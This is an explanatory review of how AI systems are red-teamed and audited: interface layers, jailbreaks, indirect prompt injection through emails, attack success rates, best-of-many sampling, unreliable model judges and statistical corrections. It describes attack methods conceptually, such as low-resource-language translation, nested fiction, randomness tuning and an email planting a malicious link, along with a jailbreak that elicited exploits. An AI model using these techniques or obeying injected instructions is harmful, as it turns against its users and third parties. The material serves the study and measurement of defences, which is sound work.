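# Red-teaming and auditing AI systems for misuse: the methods, how many problems they find, and how far evaluators agree

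## What is tested and what counts as a problem

AI red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave unsafely in order to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers include the developer's staff, outside specialists, and members of the public in competitions, and automated programs that write and send attacks now do much of the routine work. Testing starts before release, so that the developer can fix the problems found, and continues afterwards because products and known attacks change.

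### The layers of an AI interface

People and programs almost always use a language model through an AI interface, meaning the whole product, including its filters and tools. The product can be a chat window, an API (a connection through which other software sends requests) or an agent that carries out tasks.

When someone types a question into a chat window, a filter may check it first. This is usually a classifier, a small separate model that looks for signs of a dangerous request and can block it. The product then adds the developer's standing instructions, which the user normally never sees, and passes everything to the model, which has its own training to refuse certain requests. If the product includes tools, the model may search the web, open a mailbox or run code before it answers. Another filter may check the answer before it reaches the user. Developers stack these safeguards so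 that the failure of one does less damage, an approach that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update for policymakers produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls defence-in-depth.

The layers around a model can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two products built on one underlying model. In Fable 5, which is open to the public, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers questions on some sensitive topics. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5, which at launch went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The same request can therefore fail on one product and succeed on the other, so a test result applies only to the interface tested and the date of the test.

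A weakness can be in any layer of a system, including layers that have nothing to do with AI. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes several that Microsoft's red team found. Because of a gap in its training, one model that accepted both images and text usually refused illegal requests typed in the text box but often complied when the same kind of request appeared as writing on an image. A video-processing product used an outdated piece of ordinary software, through which a specially made video file could have reached the company's internal systems, and refusal training would not have prevented this. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) adds that individually safe components can form an unsafe system, and that an unreliable component can be part of a secure product if the right controls surround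 it.

### Attackers, hijackers and ordinary users

The most familiar case is a user who wants help harming people outside the conversation. For example, someone asks a chatbot to write messages that will trick pensioners into handing over their savings, gets a refusal, and keeps rewording the request until the chatbot complies. The wording that works is a jailbreak, an input with which a user gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

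In other cases the user is the target. For example, a person asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one email, from a scammer, contains hidden instructions to put a malicious link in the summary. This is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page, file or email make an AI agent act against its user. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who give a similar example, explain that it works because language models often struggle to tell their instructions apart from the material they are supposed to process.

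Some failures involve no attacker. For example, someone who has just lost a parent might ask a chatbot for advice and get an answer that makes things worse. Microsoft's testers looked for such answers by playing users in distress. They also asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's sex. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when it reaches a user who never sought it than when an attacker has worked to extract it, and they complain that most safety research assumes an attacker.

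What counts as a failure depends on the type of test. A model fails a jailbreak test if it gives the forbidden help, and an agent fails an injection test if it does what the intruder wanted. With the bereaved user, the tester has to judge whether an answer was bad for that person, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree.

Evaluators also disagree about whether a successful jailbreak exposes a problem. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk each one tested. Sixty-nine tested only risks whose definition and seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, or bomb-making questions that an encyclopedia would partly answer. Nineteen tested only for outputs that the reviewers considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaked private information, while fourteen covered both kinds and two covered neither. So in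 most of this literature, whether a successful attack has exposed a problem depends on a prior decision about what the system ought to do. The organisers of a public exercise at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference made that decision explicit. According to CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they had no standard definition of a flaw, so they counted behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave.

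### Red-teaming, audits and benchmarks

Red-teaming is easy to confuse with benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions given to every model in the same way. This makes models easy to compare, but a benchmark covers only harms that somebody has already thought of and written questions about. Red-teaming takes more human effort, but red-teamers can follow hunches and sometimes find a category of harm that no benchmark covers yet. Somebody can then write a benchmark for it.

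The size of a benchmark also limits what it can show. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a benchmark result should shift anyone's belief that a system is safe. A clean result on a modest benchmark is strong evidence of safety for harms that occur often enough, but below a certain rate of occurrence, no fixed benchmark of practical size can provide that evidence. Kaur checked eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

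An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated requirements, with or without adversarial attempts. An auditor might read documentation, inspect logs and interview staff without attacking anything, and can then state whether the system meets a given requirement. A red team cannot honestly conclude that a system meets a requirement, because its failure to break in is weak evidence that nobody could. Security specialists have also long wanted to keep the two separate for a practical reason. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from 2000 that treating red-teaming as an audit can reduce how much information people share about possible vulnerabilities.

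In practice these categories overlap. The DEF CON participants attacked a model, which is red-teaming, but they measured it against a written document, as an auditor would, and had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming starts to look like a benchmark when one program generates thousands of attacks and another scores the answers.

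### From 10,000 attempts to a count

Before a company releases a chatbot, its testers might list 200 things the chatbot should never help with and have a program try 50 differently worded approaches to each. That would make 10,000 attempts, where an attempt is one try at producing unsafe behaviour.

A judge then decides which attempts worked. The judge may be a person, a simple rule (such as checking whether the answer contains a refusal phrase) or another model. In this test the judge passes 400 attempts as successful, and each counts as a finding. When most attempts fail, even a small error rate can make a large share of the findings false. If this judge wrongly passes just 1 in 100 of the attempts that really failed, nearly a quarter of the 400 findings are false. Franco (2026) guarded against such errors in an automated campaign against two Anthropic models, with hundreds of thousands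 of attempts spread over 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three judge models re-examined every apparent success, and the count included only those that a majority confirmed.

Next, an analyst sorts the 400 findings. Perhaps 150 use the same trick of putting the request in a language that the input filter handles badly, and another 90 present the request as fiction. After the analyst merges findings that show the same weakness, 30 groups remain. Each group is one distinct problem, meaning a weakness that is counted once no matter how many findings show it.

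Several different counts can correctly describe the same test. Suppose 400 of 10,000 attempts to misuse a system succeed, and those successes expose 30 distinct flaws. A newspaper might report 400 problems, a researcher comparing chatbots would probably quote the attack success rate of 4%, and the engineer repairing the system would want the list of 30 flaws. Researchers also use "attack success rate" for the share of goals that attacks achieve. If the 400 successes fall on 60 of the 200 forbidden tasks, that rate is 30%. Anyone quoting an attack success rate has to state whether it is a share of attempts or of goals.

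Even the figure of 30, which looks the most solid, depends on how readily the analyst merges similar findings. It counts "the filter fails in languages other than English" as one problem, and counting each of the twelve languages separately would raise the total to 41. Conventional computer security catalogues general types of weakness separately from specific vulnerabilities in specific products, and Sinha and colleagues recommend a similar split for AI weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix permanently.

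Published counts need the same care. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 "distinct universal jailbreaks" for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack qualified if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one risk area. The testers built the attacks by combining about 60 publicly documented techniques, so the 448 jailbreaks are working combinations, and one fix might disable many of them. The total also depends on how the testers divided their effort. On Grok, 1,000 random combinations produced 63 of the jailbreaks, and 500 expert-guided ones produced the other 385.

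None of these numbers estimates how many problems exist. In the invented test, a weakness that appears once in 100,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 10,000, and a weakness that no tester thought to probe will not be found. Testers can plot a discovery curve, which shows the number of distinct problems found against the number of evaluators or attempts, to see whether it is still rising. Estimating how many problems remain unfound takes further assumptions. A different team might also have found a different 30 problems, because evaluators examining the same system tend to report different ones, a tendency called the evaluator effect.

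A count of problems also doesn't show how serious each one is. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply a working exploit. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon took its findings to US officials. The government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic withdrew both worldwide, and the controls lasted 19 days. This would be one problem on any tally, but its seriousness is disputed. Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, though it added a classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that harmless coding requests set off the filter more often as a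 result. Willison (2026) agreed with those who saw the prompts as ordinary defensive requests, like those programmers make to find and fix their own bugs.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has since published a draft of a common scale for jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. The draft scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four measures: how much capability it adds, how widely it applies, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to discover. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, added capability matters most, and a jailbreak that offers an attacker nothing beyond existing tools scores 0 on that measure. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

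### Origins, and the dispute over the name

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in red-teaming to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American planners in the Cold War used red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending teams to attack classified computer systems as an enemy would, and commercial security firms took up the practice. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018.

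The questions about counting also trace back to usability inspection, which software designers developed around 1990. Several evaluators separately examine the same program and list whatever would trip up a user, and someone merges the lists. The evaluators don't play an adversary, but researchers in the field soon ran into difficulties that also arise when red-teamers invent their own tests. They had to merge duplicates, and different evaluators' lists barely matched.

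People from these backgrounds mean different things by "AI red-teaming". A 2023 US presidential order, no longer in force, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues object that this definition leaves open which flaws matter, who should take part and what should happen to the results. They compared six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success. All six exposed risky behaviour, and none led to a decision against release. The researchers worry that such a loose term lets companies reassure regulators without committing to anything specific.

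At DEF CON in 2024, CSET found that most people used "AI red-teaming" to mean typing adversarial prompts into a language model. Sinha and colleagues consider that too narrow, since real attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not it involves the AI. They want AI red-teaming to become a branch of the older security discipline, and they have some evidence that the two have become separate. In their review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones, every AI paper described an attack on an AI component and none of the conventional papers did. Their opponents answer that AI systems differ in kind from other software, and that adopting security's practices would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Majumdar and colleagues would widen the term much further, to include a critical examination of the whole project, starting with whether the AI system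 is needed at all.

The number of problems found depends on how red-teaming is defined. The outdated video software in Microsoft's product counts as a finding under Sinha's definition, but not if red-teaming means prompting a model. An international standard may eventually settle the terminology. ISO/IEC, the joint standards programme for information technology, has been preparing a technical specification on AI red-teaming since April 2025, and definitions are the first item in its scope.

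## How a response is judged and a success rate computed

An attack success rate depends on the system under test, the list of harmful requests, the attacker's budget, the judge and the rule for counting successes. Changing any of the last four can change the rate greatly even when the system stays the same. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. They ran it on three small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of goals according to one judge and 2.7% according to another.

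### What a success rate measures

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow a framework that social scientists use to measure things they can't observe directly, such as how democratic a country is. A tester begins with a broad concern, for example whether strangers could get a chatbot to help them commit fraud. To make that measurable, the tester has to choose the attack goals, meaning which harmful requests matter and how often each kind should appear. The tester also sets the conditions, such as how many attempts the attacker gets and whether they can change the model's settings. Finally, the test needs a success criterion, a definition of unsafe behaviour exact enough that an ideal expert could apply it to any response.

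The test only approximates this plan. It uses a list of perhaps 100 requests in place of every request that matters, and a judge, usually a piece of software, in place of the ideal expert. If the attacker gets several attempts at each goal, a rule combines the verdicts into one. In most jailbreak research, the attack success rate is the share of goals counted as successes under this rule.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates makes sense only if both accurately estimate the same quantity. They give the example of a drug trial, where finding that more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on an old one wouldn't show that the new drug is better, however large the trial was. Accurate measurement doesn't help if the criterion is bad. For example, a tester could define unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and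 measure it perfectly. The argument doesn't apply to red-teaming that only looks for examples, since a single real jailbreak proves that a weakness exists.

### One attempt or the best of many

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer each time, an attacker who sends it 392 times has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^392). A tester who counts a goal as reached after any one success can therefore raise almost any success rate by making more attempts.

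Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison by Huang and colleagues (2023), who proposed an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They reported that it reached 89% of goals on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack that searches for a string of characters to add to each request. However, Huang and colleagues collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one response per request, after 500 steps of searching. The 89% is in effect a best-of-392 rate and the 31% a single-attempt rate, so the gap doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using the strings it built during its search.

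They then repeated the experiment, drawing 49 responses to each request at every setting. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the randomness increased. Two hypothetical models show how this can happen. In the first, every request has a 1% chance of succeeding. In the second, one request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do. Both have a single-attempt rate of 1%, but with 392 attempts per request, the rate rises to 98% for the first and stays at 1% for the second. Raising the randomness on Llama 2 spread the risk in a similar way. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but fewer had practically no chance.

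Sending the same request many times can succeed about as often as an elaborate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method succeeded on 88% of requests, and most succeeded on fewer than 60%. As a baseline, they sent each request once, unaltered, and 31% succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, using a setting that made the responses very random, and 83% succeeded at least once. The comparison is approximate because the two teams used different judges.

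The 83% probably overstates how often repeating a request produces a harmful response. The judge was a small classifier that Huang and colleagues had released. Nguyen and colleagues later used a classifier from the same source in a similar experiment, sending 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each at an ordinary randomness setting. The classifier counted 80% of the requests as successful, but a model judge with written instructions counted only 50%, and one researcher who read the responses informally estimated about 42%. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. Even 42% is worrying, because none of the 50 requests had succeeded when the team sent each of them once.

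Other combining rules are possible. For example, imagine a test in which 100 harmful requests each go out in ten different wordings, and 120 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The tester could truthfully report any of these rates:

| What the tester counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 12% |
| Goals reached by the single best wording | 30% |
| Goals reached by at least one wording | 55% |
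| Goals reached by every wording | 2% |

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends publishing the average success rate alongside the best one, because a wide gap between them means the best rate comes from an unusually effective variant. It also recommends that developers use the "at least one" rate when deciding what to patch, since an attacker can try every variant. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes requiring every attempt to succeed, which measures how dependable an attack is.

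The number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna, a small model. An attack using nested fiction succeeded on 32% of goals with one response per goal, while an automated rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed five responses, the fiction attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. This change also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

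### Test requests that were not harmful

Chu and colleagues' unaltered requests succeeded surprisingly often even at the first attempt, with overall rates of 31% to 52% depending on the model, and 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps and another about how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Answering these requests would not violate any reasonable reading of the companies' usage policies, on which Chu and colleagues had based the test.

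Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks succeeded on more than 80% of requests in the political category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the policy probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. Several of the requests are questions about whether the chatbot can produce campaign material, so a model can answer "yes, tell me more" without producing any.

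Harmless requests on the list inflate every attack's success rate, so they distort claims about how unsafe a system is more than they distort rankings of attacks. They also make comparisons between categories less reliable. A high rate for political content and a low one for violent crime may only mean that the political requests were easier to answer safely, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to match the difficulty of the two lists.

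*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside experts reviewed samples of the more technical requests used in FAR.AI's July 2026 test. The experts mostly agreed that the biology, nuclear and hacking requests were clear misuse. They agreed less on chemistry and explosives, because a technical question that states no intention can have a legitimate use.

### What different judges look for

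Nguyen and colleagues compared a keyword rule, which passes any response without a refusal phrase, with the classifier, whose developers trained it on people's choices between pairs of answers, and with a language model following the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring method. These instructions ask whether the response is a refusal, and how specific and how convincing it is on scales from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. Otherwise the score is

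score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

and anything above 0.5 counts as a success. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625 and passes, while one rated 3 for both scores exactly 0.5 and fails.

This difference in method explains much of the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% for the translation attack. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses gave the attacker nothing useful, but the keyword rule counted them as successes because they contained no refusal. The judges also can't be ranked consistently from lenient to strict. The classifier gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7% and the nested-fiction attack 0%, whereas the StrongREJECT judge gave the fiction attack 37.3%. Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, and Nguyen and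 colleagues had not checked any of the three against independent human labels.

Changing the judge can also reverse which system appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of goals with Claude Haiku and 40% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet when success was judged by a simple rule. With a ChatGPT model as judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Newer judges are designed to detect useful harmful content in a response. FAR.AI's judge uses a small OpenAI model to score each response three times: for how fully it complies, whether it addresses the attacker's actual goal, and how many items it contains from a list of harmful details written for that request. A response counts as a success only if it passes all three, but the judge doesn't check whether the instructions would work.

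### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real success, or it can pass a response that really failed. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it passes. Let *a* be the true success rate, on tests with one attempt per goal. Real successes make up a share *a* of the responses, and the judge passes a fraction TPR of them. Real failures make up the remaining 1 − *a*, and it passes a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives the rate that the tester should expect to report:

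expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply the formula to two equally unsafe systems, with *a* = 0.5 for both, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. Out of 1,000 responses from each system, 500 are real successes. On system A, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so it passes 380 real successes and 80 failures, and the tester reports a success rate of 46%. On system B, the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.30, so the judge passes 450 real successes and 150 failures, and the tester reports 60%. System B looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Two judges with these error rates would produce the same gap when scoring a single system.

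Judges make different mistakes on different systems. The developers of one attack noticed that their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for compliance, which rarely happened with other models. A judge's mistakes can also vary by attack. Adding a string of nonsense characters to a request may make a model produce rambling text that a judge mistakes for harmful advice, which would make the attack look more successful than it is. A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal such problems, so Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to publish the error rates separately for each system and each attack.

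Counting a goal as reached if any one of many attempts is judged successful raises the false positive rate. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed responses and makes these mistakes independently. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if an attacker makes 50 attempts at each goal and every one fails, the judge will still mark 39.5% of the goals as reached, because 1 − 0.99^50 = 0.395.

### The "coin flip" audit

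*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a large audit of model judges under attack conditions. The researchers used 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to run five kinds of attack on four open-weight models. A StrongREJECT judge screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They rated each response from 1 to 5, and 3 or more counted as harmful. The labellers assessed whether the model had complied, so dangerous-sounding instructions counted even if they would fail in practice. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label the rest. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-not decisions.

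The researchers then tested four other published judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. For the main accuracy test they used 2,746 responses, chosen so that half the responses for each pairing of model and attack were harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. On responses to unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B, a larger Google model.

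On Llama's responses, JailJudge's scores separated harmful responses from harmless ones poorly. Measured across all possible pass marks, the results ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a badly chosen pass mark didn't explain the failure. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because on several types of request the four judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. A majority vote, like the one Franco used to confirm jailbreaks, gives less protection if the judges make the same mistakes.

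The researchers attribute the failures to three differences between the material developers use to validate judges and the material red-teaming produces. Attacks distort a model's output, sometimes into text unlike anything in the judge's training data. Models also differ in writing style, so a judge that works on one model's output may misclassify another's. Finally, some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence. These differences interact, so nobody can predict a judge's accuracy on a new combination of attack, model and harm from its accuracy on old ones.

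In one comparison, judging errors changed which attack looked best. Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request, had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the researchers allowed for false positives. Sending so many copies gives a judge thousands of chances to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one. Attacks that use a judge's scores to guide their search can exploit its mistakes more directly.

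The audit's headline figure covers only responses that one screening judge had already flagged. This sample leaves out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so a judge can score well on ordinary validation data and still do poorly in the audit. Suppose a test produces 900 obvious refusals and 100 doubtful responses. A judge that gets every refusal right and half of the doubtful responses wrong is 95% accurate overall, but no better than chance on the doubtful ones. The audit can't show how many real jailbreaks the screening judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses it had rejected.

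The researchers propose that testers keep testing each request until a judge has flagged several responses to it, because one flagged response is weak evidence that the model gave real help. They also propose reducing reported success rates to allow for false positives. For future tests, they released ReliableBench, a subset of 41 kinds of request on which the judges' average accuracy was 70%, and JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 responses that most of the judges got wrong. JudgeStressTest should help developers build better judges. Judges are more accurate on ReliableBench because it leaves out the harms they find hardest to recognise, so a model could do well on it while remaining weak on those harms.

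### How well models match human judgements of harm

Model judges have done much better in other checks. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a version of LlamaGuard-3, one of the four judges in the audit, agreed with two human raters' consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses. All five of its mistakes were harmless responses that it labeled as successful attacks. This result doesn't contradict the audit, because the sample was small and the models and attacks were different, but it shows how much a judge's apparent accuracy depends on the responses it has to judge.

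*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that an automated grader and a person agreed less often on difficult responses. The grader judged each response five times, and a person then checked a sample. They agreed 79% of the time when the grader's five verdicts were unanimous, but only 56% of the time, no better than chance, when the verdicts differed. In a sample weighted towards difficult responses, the person confirmed 85% of the successes that the grader reported, but the grader caught only 69% of the successes that the person identified. Repeating an automated judgement can therefore be an easy way to find the responses that need human review.

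FAR.AI's three-part judge also tends to miss successful jailbreaks. The team labelled 600 responses by hand, and the judge agreed with 89.0% of the labels. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real ones. At those rates, more than nine in ten of the responses it counted as jailbreaks in this sample were real, a far higher share than for the audit's judges. One reason may be the list of harmful details that FAR.AI prepared for each request. The agreement figure is probably somewhat too high, because the team rechecked every response on which the judge and the labeller had disagreed, without showing labellers the earlier verdicts, but didn't recheck those on which they had agreed.

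The missed jailbreaks matter because FAR.AI sets a 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes for every combination, one that works on every request will score about 76% and barely qualify, and one that works on 90% will score about 69% and fail. The misses are probably not so evenly spread, but the 448 universal jailbreaks reported for Grok 4.5 are more likely to be an undercount than an overcount. Timm and colleagues say their testing may have produced more jailbreaks than the judge recognised.

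Studies of earlier general-purpose models tested more broadly whether a model's judgments of harm resemble people's. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) used 350 chatbot conversations that 112 people had each rated for safety. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the average human rating, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers reduced its ratings to safe or unsafe, like the human raters' own, GPT-4 was closer to the average than about 81% of the individual raters were. People often rated conversations unsafe when a chatbot gave medical, legal or personal advice, even if the advice seemed harmless, while GPT-4 usually rated them safe. GPT-4 was stricter than people when a user said something prejudiced and the chatbot failed to object.

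Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*. Pairs of students ranked answers from three small models by harmfulness, and three large models from 2024 ranked the same answers. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the large models scored between 0.53 and 0.60 against the students, but between 0.70 and 0.79 against one another. The students also found more of the answers harmful than the models did. This fits the audit's finding that judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. Checking one model judge against another therefore can't replace checking it against people, although people don't always agree among themselves.

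### Attempts needed per success

Testers can also report how much effort a success takes. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so a 1% chance means 100 attempts. This is easier to interpret than a success rate reported without the number of attempts allowed. It is also more useful to defenders, because an attacker who needs 10,000 attempts has more opportunities to give up or get caught than one who needs ten.

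*TRACE* (2026) gives a version for tests in which the attacker's budget varies from goal to goal:

cost per success = average budget per goal / share of goals reached

The budget can be measured in attempts or any other unit of effort. If an attacker spends an average of 20 attempts per goal and reaches 10% of the goals, each success takes 200 attempts on average. Dividing this by the figure for the same model without its defence shows how much work the defence adds. If the undefended model takes 10 attempts per success, the defence makes the attacker need 20 times as many.

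In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI defines a model's robustness as the dollar cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search with its toolkit. The cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 if the attacker wanted help only with hacking, and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI could only estimate a minimum cost, which it put above $14,000.

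These prices depend heavily on the attacker's skill. On Gemini, about one in 56 random combinations was a universal jailbreak, compared with nearly half of those an experienced red-teamer chose. The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for ranking models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend, and Timm and colleagues report that the ranking stayed the same under other ways of calculating the cost.

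Measuring effort still requires a good judge. If the judge misses a quarter of real successes, each success appears to take about a third more effort, while false positives make it appear to take less. A single average also hides the difference between a system where every request has a small chance of succeeding and one where a few requests always do. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the share of goals reached against the number of attempts. The curve stays flat if the same few requests always succeed, and keeps rising if repeated attempts succeed on more of them. They also recommend allowing the unaltered requests as many attempts as the attack, to show how much the attack itself contributes.

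### What corrections can repair

If a tester knows a judge's two error rates, simple algebra recovers the true success rate. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

*a* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A in the earlier example, this is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5. For system B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), which is also 0.5, so the correction removes the false difference between them. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to model judges and shows how to calculate the remaining uncertainty.

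The tester has to estimate the two error rates by having people label a sample of responses, and the number of labels needed depends on the judge. If the judge from system B scored a very large test and people labelled 100 real successes and 100 real failures, a corrected rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, by Lee and colleagues' formula. With a judge close to chance, say with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, the same 200 labels would give a margin of about 69 points, and the estimate would be worthless. Bringing the margin back to 9 points would take roughly 12,000 labels. This is because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, so when that gap is small, small errors in the estimated error rates cause large errors in the corrected rate. With such a judge, the tester would do better to have people judge the responses directly or to find another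 judge.

The judge must also make mistakes at the same rates in the labelled sample as in the test. The share of real successes can differ between the two, because the formula treats successes and failures separately. The ICML audit found that a judge's accuracy changes with the model and the attack, so a tester comparing four models under five attacks may need 20 labelled samples, one for each combination.

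The audit's own, simpler correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. This removes false successes but does not add back real ones that the judge missed. For the two systems above, it would give 38% and 45%, both below the true 50% and still unequal. The correction suits a tester mainly worried about exaggerated claims, and it requires labels only for flagged responses. With a judge like FAR.AI's, which misses many more successes than it falsely reports, it would move the estimate further from the true rate.

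Best-of-many results need a different check because the judge's errors accumulate over the attempts and may also affect which response is selected for the final verdict. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, from generating the responses to selecting one and reaching a verdict on the goal. This would require people to check a sample of goals as well as a sample of single responses.

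Adjusting for judge error does not correct for harmless requests in the test set, or convert a best-of-392 rate into a single-attempt rate. If the testers kept every request, response and verdict, someone else can remove the harmless requests, apply a different judge and recalculate the success rate under another counting rule. Testers often keep too little for this. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their case study because the original records were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

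## Experts who test by hand

In many expert exercises, a specialist spends hours or days with one system, follows up whatever looks odd and reports the weaknesses. These exercises aren't designed to produce a success rate. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company has worked with outside experts since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's own red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024.

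### Choosing risks and testers

Planners of an exercise first decide which harms to look for. At OpenAI, they ask what could go wrong, who would suffer and who or what would cause it. For GPT-4 they gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the chance that the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3 they were more concerned about misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people. The planners then look for testers with the relevant expertise. Scientists, for example, assessed how well the o1 models could write biology protocols. Ahmad and colleagues also consider testers' ages, languages and home countries, partly because someone who knows a region's politics can recognise a harm that an engineer would miss.

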